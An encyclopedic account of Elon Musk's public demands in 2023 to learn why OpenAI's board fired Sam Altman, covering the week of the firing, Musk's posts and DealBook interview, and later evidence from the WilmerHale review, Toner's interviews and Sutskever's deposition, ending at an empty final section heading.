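# Elon Musk's public demands to know why OpenAI fired Sam Altman in 2023

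## The firing of Sam Altman and Musk's ties to OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its founders, and gave the public almost no reason. Altman had his job back within days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and by 2023 ran a competing company, publicly asked the board to explain its decision. The reason for the firing stayed in dispute for years. Musk later sued, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that in May 2026 a jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

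### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever (Fortune, 2023). Their stated mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would benefit everybody. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reports that in 2015 they announced pledges of $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the first few years.

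By 2019, OpenAI had realised that donations would not pay for the enormous amounts of computing power needed to train large AI systems. The nonprofit therefore set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money and pay them returns of up to 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. Microsoft invested billions of dollars on these terms without getting a seat on the board.

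Other investors had even less say. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) describes an internal chart showing that the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company in which employees and investors held stakes. The venture capital funds had bought their shares through tender offers (offers to buy out existing holders) and had no directors on the board either. The arrangement was meant to keep any one corporation from controlling a technology that might prove dangerous. It also allowed the board to fire the chief executive of a company worth about $80 billion without consulting or warning its investors.

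In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Brockman, the president and chairman; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman.

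The board decided by majority, which required four of its six votes. With Altman and Brockman on the other side, the three outside directors could not have acted without Sutskever. He was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, so people who wanted to know the reason for the firing naturally looked to him first.

### What the board announced

Brockman described the dismissal on X that night, in a post that Mollman (2023) quoted in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*. By his account, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. When Altman joined the video call, every director except Brockman was there. Sutskever told Altman that he was fired and that the news would be out very soon. Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before everyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

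OpenAI (2023) announced the firing in a short notice on its website. It said that after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in its duties. The board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive. Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job at the company.

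The board accused Altman of dishonesty without saying what he had been less than candid about or when, and it gave no example. It also didn't say who had carried out the review or what they had looked at. It did restate the mission of making AGI benefit all humanity, which readers could take as a hint about safety or as boilerplate.

The first day's reports gave conflicting reasons for the firing. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, as Mollman relayed, that AI safety was central to the affair and that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to turn the technology into products. But on Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the cause was not "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He instead cited a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to RTÉ's *Timeline*. Lightcap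 was not a director, so this was not the board's own explanation.

### From 17 to 22 November

- Friday 17 November: Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman quit that evening, and three senior researchers resigned too, according to reporting by The Information that Tech Brew (2023) summarised.
- Saturday 18 November: Investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Employees reposted one of his messages with heart emojis to show where they stood. The turmoil also put at risk a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.
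- Sunday 19 November: Altman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. He wanted the board that had fired him to step down, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. The talks failed. Late that night the board replaced Murati, who had herself moved to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.
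- Monday 20 November: Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to report on what had led to the firing, as CNN (2023) reported. The staff sent the board an open letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it, and apologised in public.
- Tuesday 21 November: Just after 10 p.m. in California OpenAI announced a "deal in principle" for Altman's return, with a new initial board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. On the American east coast it was already Wednesday, and Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, carries the date of 22 November.

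The employees' letter decided the matter, because about 97% of the company was threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Microsoft had already promised to take them. Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) counted roughly 745 signatures from about 770 employees; a Financial Times report in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the number at 747 by the end of Monday. OpenAI also depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. The directors still had all their formal powers, but they might soon have had very little left to govern. Reuters' sources, whom RTÉ cites, said that the board had approached the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger and taking the top job. On Monday night D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still holding out.

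"I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," Sutskever wrote on X on Monday, adding that he had never meant to harm OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). He did not say that the board had been wrong about Altman, or why he had acted in the first place. Testifying in 2026, he said he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026), which leaves open whether he still believed in the case against Altman.

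OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November. Sutskever lost his seat on the board, and Altman wrote that the company was discussing how Sutskever could continue working there, as Fortune (2023) reported. Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Anyone seeking the full story from the board now had to ask three members, two of whom had not been on it when Altman was fired.

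### Musk as founder, donor and rival

Musk has often told the story of how OpenAI began, including on Lex Fridman's podcast on 9 November 2023, eight days before OpenAI fired Altman. He said his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, did not care about AI safety and once called Musk a "speciesist" for taking the side of humans. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind and employed, by Musk's estimate, about two thirds of the world's AI researchers. Musk wanted a counterweight to Google. In 2015 he and Altman discussed one with several others over dinner at a Silicon Valley hotel, and OpenAI followed.

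The new laboratory needed Sutskever, who was then at Google and was a leading expert in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, tried to keep him at Google while Musk tried to recruit him, and Sutskever "went back and forth" before he chose OpenAI. Musk called this one of the toughest recruiting battles of his life and "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful". The recruitment also ended Musk's friendship with Page, who "refused to speak to me ever again", Musk testified in 2026, as quoted by The Decoder. On the podcast, Musk described Sutskever as "a good human" with a "good heart".

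Musk also gave OpenAI $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He had once offered far more. In a 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued, Musk urged the founders to announce $1 billion and said he would cover whatever others did not. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk testified that he had provided "all of the initial funding", but given OpenAI's figures, "early funder" is a safer description.

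Musk left OpenAI because of a dispute over control. Most of the detail comes from partly redacted emails that OpenAI selected and published while defending itself against Musk in court. By 2017 the founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars, and they and Musk discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. A go-between, Shivon Zilis, reported that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50 and 60% of the shares. In September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, and that on a board of sixteen he would have only about a quarter of the influence.

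On 20 September 2017, in an email that OpenAI (2024) reproduced, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that the structure under negotiation could leave him with absolute control over AGI, and said that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". In a passage addressed to Altman, they wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgments during the negotiation, that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They also credited him with standing up to Musk when they had not. Musk had therefore read about their doubts about Altman six years before Sutskever voted to fire Altman.

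Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would not fund what might turn out to be their startup. He added, "Discussions are over." Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and in January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" against Google. The others rejected the proposal, and he left in February.

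OpenAI (2018) publicly announced that Musk was leaving the board because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI, and that his departure would remove a possible future conflict of interest. Musk did tell the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but the announcement left out the quarrel. Altman later testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and that Musk's departure had raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" style. Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and had deliberately chosen a charity.

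From then on Musk criticised OpenAI from outside, especially for its partnership with Microsoft. In early 2023 he complained on Twitter, now X, that it had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", which was "not what I intended at all". That March, according to OpenAI's timeline, he started his own AI company, xAI. It announced its chatbot, Grok, at the beginning of November, weeks before the firing. Mollman's *Sam Altman sheds light on feud with Elon Musk* (2023) collects the insults that followed. Altman mocked Grok's "cringey boomer humor", and Musk renamed OpenAI's best model "GPT-Snore". Altman had also called Musk a "jerk" on another podcast, while granting that he "really does care about a good future with AGI".

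Fortune (2023) reported on 25 November that Musk wanted an explanation. Musk knew the people involved. He had recruited Sutskever, thought well of him, and had some grounds for believing that he would not turn on a colleague lightly, but his inside knowledge was almost six years old. He was also a competitor, so he could be sincerely worried and still stand to gain from the answer. OpenAI's competitors had much to gain from its trouble that week. Customers were calling Anthropic and another rival, Cohere, and one investor told the Financial Times that other companies were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff. Altman later accused xAI of trying to poach OpenAI's people too.

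## What Musk said and how people reacted, November and December 2023

Musk made most of his case on X, the social network he owns, in short replies to other people's posts. He started on the weekend after the firing, while investors were still trying to get Altman back, and was still raising the subject in December. Indian newspapers covered him closely and sometimes dated his posts a day later than they appeared in the United States.

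### The posts of 19 and 20 November

Musk made his first demand in a reply to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally, according to South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk says risk of advanced AI is so high*. "Given the risk and power of advanced AI", Musk wrote, the public "should be informed" of why the board felt it had to take "such drastic action". Another X user suspected that some "bombshell variable" unknown to outsiders was behind the firing. Musk replied only "Exactly", as Mollman reported in *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO* (2023).

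On Sunday 19 November, Musk commented "Uh oh" on a 6 October post in which Sutskever had written that people who value intelligence "above all other human qualities" were "gonna have a bad time". The post mentioned neither OpenAI nor Altman, but Musk connected it to the firing. When a YouTuber who covers Tesla called it the scariest quote they had read in a long time, Musk replied, "I am very worried." He added that Sutskever "has a good moral compass and does not seek power" and would not have acted so drastically "unless he felt it was absolutely necessary". Benzinga's *Elon Musk 'Very Worried' About OpenAI Boardroom Battle* reports the exchange.

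The Tribune's *OpenAI board must tell why they sacked Sam Altman as CEO* quotes two more posts from Sunday or Monday. In one, Musk called it "very important" for the public to know why the board had felt so strongly, because if the reason was AI safety, it "would affect all of Earth". In the other, he pointed out that OpenAI was not publicly traded and that "all the money in the world won't matter if AI goes wrong". He did not yet claim to know that safety was the reason.

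Then Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing, and Musk asked him directly, "Why did you take such a drastic action?" If OpenAI was doing something "potentially dangerous to humanity", he added, "the world needs to know". Storyboard18's *Elon Musk wonders if OpenAI doing something 'dangerous to humanity'* (2023) dates this to Tuesday, but the article is timestamped 9:29 a.m. in India, when it was still Monday evening in California, so Musk asked within hours of the apology.

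### The anonymous letter

On 21 November Musk posted a link to a letter addressed to OpenAI's board and signed "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees", and wrote, "These seem like concerns worth investigating." Gizmodo published the full letter but found no evidence that it was real. Gizmodo's writer thought it might well be a hoax, though one with oddly specific details.

The unidentified authors accused Altman and Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". They wrote that Altman had told researchers to delay reporting progress on "secret" projects, ordered investigations of employees, including Sutskever, without management's knowledge, and made conflicting promises about who would get computing power. They said staff turnover was around 50% between January 2018 and July 2020, and believed the company had pushed many people out to ease its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit.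 They wanted the investigation that Shear had promised to go back as far as August 2018 and to hear from former employees in private.

The letter first circulated through a link on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and the page crashed under the traffic. Someone copied the text to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Musk linked to that copy. His fans then filled that person's comments with abuse until the person took the copy down. The person told Gizmodo that the letter's writers had sent a thank-you message, but did not know whether the letter was authentic. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's questions.

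About a week later, a source told the newsletter Platformer that the board had never received any such letter (*The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*). That doesn't settle who wrote it, but it makes the letter a strange appeal to the board, since its writers had apparently published it without sending it to the directors.

Even if the letter was genuine, it gave very little support to the idea that OpenAI had made a dangerous discovery. The secret projects it described ended because they had not produced enough results quickly enough. Most of the complaints concerned honesty and the treatment of staff. One was that Altman had used the nonprofit's resources for personal goals, driven by "his grudge against Elon". Musk was therefore passing on unverified accusations in a quarrel that involved him.

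### "What did Ilya see?"

Late on Thursday 23 November, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who ridicules those who fear AI as "doomers", posted the phrase that people remember, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Musk agreed within hours, writing "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam" and asking what it had been. *Elon Musk warns 'something scared' OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) set the exchange beside a new Reuters report about a letter in which OpenAI researchers had supposedly warned the board of a powerful discovery. The company had then acknowledged to its staff a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Musk called the Q* news "extremely concerning" and punned on it with "Q*Anon", after the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk tweets 'Q\*Anon' after OpenAI's new Q\* platform teased*.

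On Monday, Musk had asked whether OpenAI might be doing something dangerous. By the end of the week he was assuming that something had scared Sutskever, although Sutskever had not publicly said so. The Q* report is the most likely reason for the change, but Musk did not give one.

### The DealBook interview and an offer of work

On 29 November the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Musk on stage at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. Sorkin turned to OpenAI after about 45 minutes, according to Rev's transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview* (2023). Musk repeated that Sutskever had "a strong moral compass" and "really sweats it over questions of what is right", and that the world should know Sutskever's reason.

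Sorkin asked whether the two had spoken. "I've reached out, but he doesn't want to talk to anyone," Musk said. He had talked to a lot of other people and had "not found anyone who knows why". He asked Sorkin, "Have you?" Sorkin replied that he thought everybody was still trying to find out. By his own account, then, even Musk, a well-connected co-founder of OpenAI, had not learned the reason.

Musk then posed a dilemma: if the board had a serious reason, the public ought to hear it, and if it did not, the directors "should resign". He said he had "mixed feelings" about Altman and alluded to Tolkien: "The ring of power can corrupt, and he has the ring of power." He did not think the reason for the firing was trivial, and he was "quite concerned that there's some dangerous element of AI that they've created". Sorkin suggested the word "Discovered", and Musk said yes. When Sorkin pressed him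 on whether he thought they had discovered something, Musk replied, "That'd be my guess."

Musk presented the dangerous discovery as a guess, and the word "discovered" was Sorkin's. Headlines that used the word "warns" had made Musk sound much more certain than he was. In the same conversation, he described how OpenAI had gone from an open-source charity to a closed-source company worth about $90 billion, and asked, "Is this legal?" He sued OpenAI three months later.

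Musk's last remark of the year on the matter was something like a job offer to Sutskever. On 8 December, Business Insider reported that Sutskever had become "invisible" at OpenAI. An X user shared the article and suggested that Sutskever join Tesla, and Musk added, "or xAI". Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever—the OpenAI chief scientist*, pointed out what such a move would mean in the competition for AI researchers. Musk, who had earlier recruited Sutskever from Google, would evidently have been glad to hire him away from OpenAI.

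### The argument, step by step

Musk never set out his reasoning in one place, but his posts and the interview fit together as follows:

1. Sutskever is conscientious and does not want power for himself.
2. A man like that would take such drastic action only for a grave reason.
3. At a laboratory that is trying to build AGI, a grave reason is probably a matter of safety, perhaps a dangerous discovery.
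4. Danger from advanced AI would affect everybody, so everybody is entitled to know the reason.

Musk's view of Sutskever's character is the best-supported part of his argument. Musk had known Sutskever well years earlier, and reporting at the time also described Sutskever as worried about safety. Storyboard18 carried a report that Sutskever felt Altman was releasing software too quickly. But the argument concerns only one director, and it took four to remove Altman. Musk offered no theory of why D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had voted the same way. The reason for the firing must also have convinced these three, who did not work in the laboratory and held out longer than Sutskever did.

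It is shakier to infer from Sutskever's character that he had a grave reason. Musk said Sutskever acted because he "felt" it was necessary, but a conscientious man can feel that and be wrong or know only half the facts. Within three days Sutskever regretted the decision and promised to do all he could to reunite the company. When Altman's return was settled he wrote, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am," as Mollman reported. Someone who had just seen a threat to humanity would be unlikely to celebrate the return of the man he had thought unfit to handle it. Sutskever may have been under heavy pressure, or more frightened of the company falling apart. Still, his reversal was probably the best evidence anyone had in November 2023 against the guess that he had seen such a threat, and at DealBook Musk argued as though Sutskever had never changed his mind.

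The weakest step is inferring a dangerous discovery from a grave reason. Directors who catch a chief executive misleading them have a grave reason to dismiss him, whatever the company makes, and a lack of candour was the only thing OpenAI's board had alleged. Safety could also have been a concern without any discovery. The board might have thought that Altman was releasing ordinary products too fast, or that he was misleading it about safety precautions, which would have been a complaint about both honesty and safety. A discovery that frightened Sutskever was one of several possibilities, and a fairly specific one.

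One problem with the dilemma is that a serious reason can still be confidential, for example because it rests on complaints that employees made in private. And if Musk had guessed right, full publication might have been a bad idea, since details of how a dangerous system works could help others build one. A board in that position might do better to go to a government or an independent investigator.

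Musk's alternative was for the board to resign, but that had mostly been settled before he proposed it. Under the deal of 21 November, only D'Angelo was to keep his seat, and the new board was going to commission an independent investigation. The departures did not mean that the reason for firing Altman had been trivial, because the directors gave way to a revolt by staff and investors, most of whom did not know the reason. The board could also have had a serious reason and handled it badly. Platformer took a similar view. It said the directors had explained themselves terribly and disqualified themselves from governing the company, but that there was a case for publishing at least some of the investigation's findings.

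Musk's first post, which asked only that the public "be informed", made a stronger case than his guess on stage ten days later about the reason for the firing. OpenAI had asked the public to trust a board that answered to no shareholders to look after humanity's interest in a powerful technology. That board had then accused the chief executive of a lack of candour, refused to give an example and been overruled within days. If Altman had misled the directors, people who relied on them as a check needed to know, and if he had not, he was owed a correction. This argument doesn't depend on a dangerous discovery or on any view of Sutskever's character.

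### Who else was asking

Andreessen was an unlikely person to share Musk's question. On the Saturday after the firing he posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, the belief that society should push innovation and capitalism as far as they will go. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) records that he also reposted a message to "doomer people" that called the firing a "ridiculous stunt". Five days later he asked what Sutskever had seen. He gave no reason for asking, and his "Seriously though" reads more like curiosity than alarm.

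Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, wrote on the Sunday that he felt "sick to his stomach", though for a different reason. He said a board with no financial interest "was supposed to look out for humanity", and the people with money at stake were about to push it out. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," he wrote, in a passage that Mollman (2023) quoted in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus*. Marcus thought the mission might be in danger "if there was any substance at all to the Board's concerns". His argument did not depend on knowing what those concerns were, since a board that investors could overrule so quickly could not guard against a real danger either. Some weeks later Marcus added that if the directors had been steering OpenAI back to its original purpose, "we should be praising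 them, not burying them".

The technology writer Eric Newcomer looked at Altman's past instead, writing that Altman had "a history of fractious corporate breakups" and that the directors were "not the first people to question Altman's integrity". OpenAI's own managers, like Musk and people who feared AI, wanted to know why the board had fired Altman. Mollman quotes Lightcap on the "multiple conversations" that he and others had held with the board to understand its reasons.

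Without waiting for an answer, Sacks, an ally of Musk, proposed settling the crisis by bringing Altman back, appointing a board of founders and investors with "skin in the game", and replacing the nonprofit with an ordinary corporation. He also thought Musk should receive shares for having put in the first "$40M+", according to Lichtenberg.

### A rival's motives

Other people distrusted Musk himself. The Business Insider article that the South China Morning Post carried pointed out that Musk's own AI company would probably benefit from the chaos. Capital Brief, an Australian business publication, called him an "unlikely ally" for OpenAI's board, given the "questionable governance" of his own businesses, but agreed that the boards of powerful technology companies needed more scrutiny.

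Morris (2023), in *Elon Musk is enjoying changing the subject to OpenAI's implosion*, noted that the timing was convenient for Musk. Big advertisers were leaving X because he had appeared to endorse an antisemitic post, and the firing pushed that story out of the headlines. X could lose up to $75 million in revenue, according to a *New York Times* estimate cited by Platformer. Morris found that most of Musk's posts about Altman that weekend consisted of a laughing emoji. Musk also joked that Clippy, the cartoon paperclip in old Microsoft software, "might paperclip us all", and that Altman and Brockman would now have to use Microsoft Teams. On Monday he announced that "xAI is burning the 4am oil".

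The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk—Who Cofounded OpenAI—Is Reveling in Its Tailspin* collects more of Musk's joking posts. He suggested "Instability.AI" as a new web address for OpenAI, and when somebody wished the "entertainment" would stop so they could sleep, he replied, "Same." The article also quotes his serious posts.

Musk's jokes are hard to reconcile with his being "very worried" that a laboratory had built something dangerous. But he had been warning about AI for years before he had a rival product to sell, and he jokes about nearly everything. As for the suggestion that he was changing the subject, he did not cause the firing, and at DealBook he answered questions about the advertisers at length before Sorkin brought up OpenAI. He also called the offending post possibly the "worst and dumbest" he had ever written. His stake in OpenAI's troubles is a good reason not to accept his guess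 without evidence, especially since he had no inside information, but that stake has no bearing on whether the board owed the public an explanation.

No public reply to Musk from Sutskever or the board has come to light. The closest thing to an answer came from Toner. By early December she had left the board and told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a remark Mollman quoted, that the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust".

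## What has been learned about the reason for the firing, 2023 to 2026

Evidence that has emerged since 2023 answers most of Musk's question. Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman because they had stopped believing what he told them. None of the four has publicly attributed the firing to a frightening discovery. But some of Altman's alleged false statements were about safety reviews, so Musk had reason to suspect that safety was involved. The evidence took more than two years to emerge and came mostly from people with their own interests to defend. The sworn evidence exists only because Musk sued.

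### The early denials and Q*

Lightcap issued the first denial in a memo to staff on 18 November, which said that neither malfeasance nor safety practices were the reason for the firing. Axios published the full text in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that managers could say this "definitively", but also that the announcement "took us all by surprise". He knew only what the directors had told him, and he needed to calm a frightened workforce.

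Shear was better placed to know, because the directors had explained their reasoning to him while hiring him. At about one in the morning on 20 November, Shear (2023) wrote on X that he had checked the reasoning before accepting the job. He said the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that", but he didn't say what it was. He also had an interest in reassuring staff and investors that OpenAI would go on selling products, and said in the next sentence that he would not have taken the job if it were going to stop. Because he wrote "specific disagreement", his statement would also fit a board that had no quarrel with Altman over any particular product but did not trust his word on safety.

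Sutskever gave staff a similar explanation, saying that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise the development of AI, according to a report by The Information cited in Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*.

Most of the talk of a dangerous discovery came from a Reuters report published on Wednesday 22 November, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity, but they didn't specify the danger. The sources called the letter one factor among a longer list of grievances, which included concern about selling advances before understanding their consequences. Reuters could not obtain the letter, and the people who had supposedly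 written it did not respond.

The discovery was Q*, a model that, given vast computing resources, could reportedly solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils. The language models of the time wrote by predicting the next word and could answer the same question differently each time, whereas a maths problem has one right answer. Researchers were excited because a system that reliably found that answer might be reasoning, and might one day do scientific work. Reuters could not verify what Q* could do, but a remark by Altman lent the story some support. The day before the board fired him, he told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room "when we sort of push the veil of ignorance back".

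Other reporters' sources contradicted the story almost at once. Reuters had first reported that Murati told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, replied that Murati had only told staff what the media were reporting, without commenting on whether it was true. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) reports that reply and a source's statement that the board never received such a letter and that research progress did not contribute to the firing. Platformer also reported that the board had received no letter about Q*. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger, a news site, that it was not clear anybody had ever written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

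All of these sources were anonymous, and the three outlets may have spoken to the same few people, so their reports shouldn't count as three independent denials. Still, no copy of the letter has become public.

Altman later called the Q\* story "an unfortunate leak", as BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* reports. That more or less confirmed that the project existed, but not that it had anything to do with his firing. In the same interview, Murati said the events had nothing to do with AI safety. She was working for Altman again by then, and the public did not yet know that she had supplied much of the case against him.

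### Toner's first account and the WilmerHale review

Toner was the first of the four directors to give an interview about the firing. In December 2023, the press attributed to her the statement that it was about a lack of trust and not AI safety. That statement is the reporters' paraphrase in her *Wall Street Journal* interview, which Kanebridge News reprinted as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. Her direct quotations are less sweeping. She said the goal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". In a post on X, quoted in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), she wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

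Toner would not give the *Journal* any specifics, but people familiar with the matter described one episode. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper on AI safety that criticised the effect of ChatGPT's launch on other companies and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. Altman told her that she had harmed OpenAI, then lobbied the other directors to remove her. When some of them discussed this with each other, they concluded that he had misled one director into thinking that another wanted her out. This added to several directors' existing doubts about his honesty. The same people said that Altman offered to apologise for how he had treated Toner but did not do so before he returned.

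She was not a neutral witness, since Altman had tried to remove her and she was defending a decision that had gone badly wrong. Sutskever, who had voted with her, later testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had at one point supported removing her.

The official inquiry began on 8 December 2023, when a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. WilmerHale concluded that:

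- a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the firing, and the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons;
- the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners;
- the board had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond;
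- the board had the right to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The published summary of WilmerHale's review is good evidence against the dangerous-discovery explanation, because the firm had access to the documents and spoke to members of the old board. The public learned much less from it about Altman. The lawyers confirmed that the directors meant it when they accused him of a lack of candour in announcing the firing, but the summary includes no example and no finding on whether he had misled them. OpenAI, which published the summary, had a clear interest in ending the matter, since it put Altman back on the board and expressed full confidence in him in the same announcement.

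### Altman's answer and Toner's fuller account

Later that month, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman the popular question directly. "Ilya has not seen AGI. None of us have seen AGI," Altman replied in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He praised Sutskever for taking the dangers of AGI very seriously and said the two had discussed them at length.

Altman was not under oath and had a very strong interest in the answer. His answer was also narrower than Musk's question, because a system can be frightening and still fall well short of AGI. Altman said that on the day of the firing he "couldn't get much in the way of answers" about why the board had acted. He called the directors "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made poor decisions under pressure.

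Toner gave details in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said Altman had for years made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". According to Fortune (2024), she also denied that a technological advance had frightened the directors.

Toner gave several examples. The board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. He had also, she said, given them inaccurate information on multiple occasions about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

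Taylor and Summers, who were running the board by then, wrote in *The Economist* to dispute Toner's and McCauley's accounts. WilmerHale's findings supported them, at least about the motive. But its finding that OpenAI's products had not alarmed the directors doesn't rebut the charge that Altman misinformed them about safety procedures.

### Sutskever under oath

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's federal suit. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces parts of his testimony. He had been discussing Altman with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then prepared a 52-page memo for the three. On its first page he wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had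 thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination."

He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

The examples the lawyers went through are mostly about management. Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, which Sutskever considered lying. When Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, Altman had neither accepted nor refused. Another section is about Altman's alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving him critical feedback.

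OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked where the memo's claims had come from, and her questions weakened its credibility. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. So did a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati said she had heard this from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's previous job. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had.

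One section of the memo did concern safety. Sutskever headed it "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason Kwon was a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in question, had gone through the board, and whether Altman had supported or opposed that. Sutskever didn't know. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He did not withdraw the accusation, and he said no when Eddy asked whether new facts had changed his view.

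Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a run of departures during 2023. He now thought the process had been "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about losing Altman.

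Sutskever had conflicting financial interests. He had left OpenAI in 2024 and started an AI company, Safe Superintelligence. But he still held a stake in OpenAI, which had gained value since he left, and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. On his lawyer's instructions, he would not disclose the stake's value. His admissions about the memo's sources are probably the most reliable part of his testimony, since they made him look careless.

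### The New Yorker investigation and the trial

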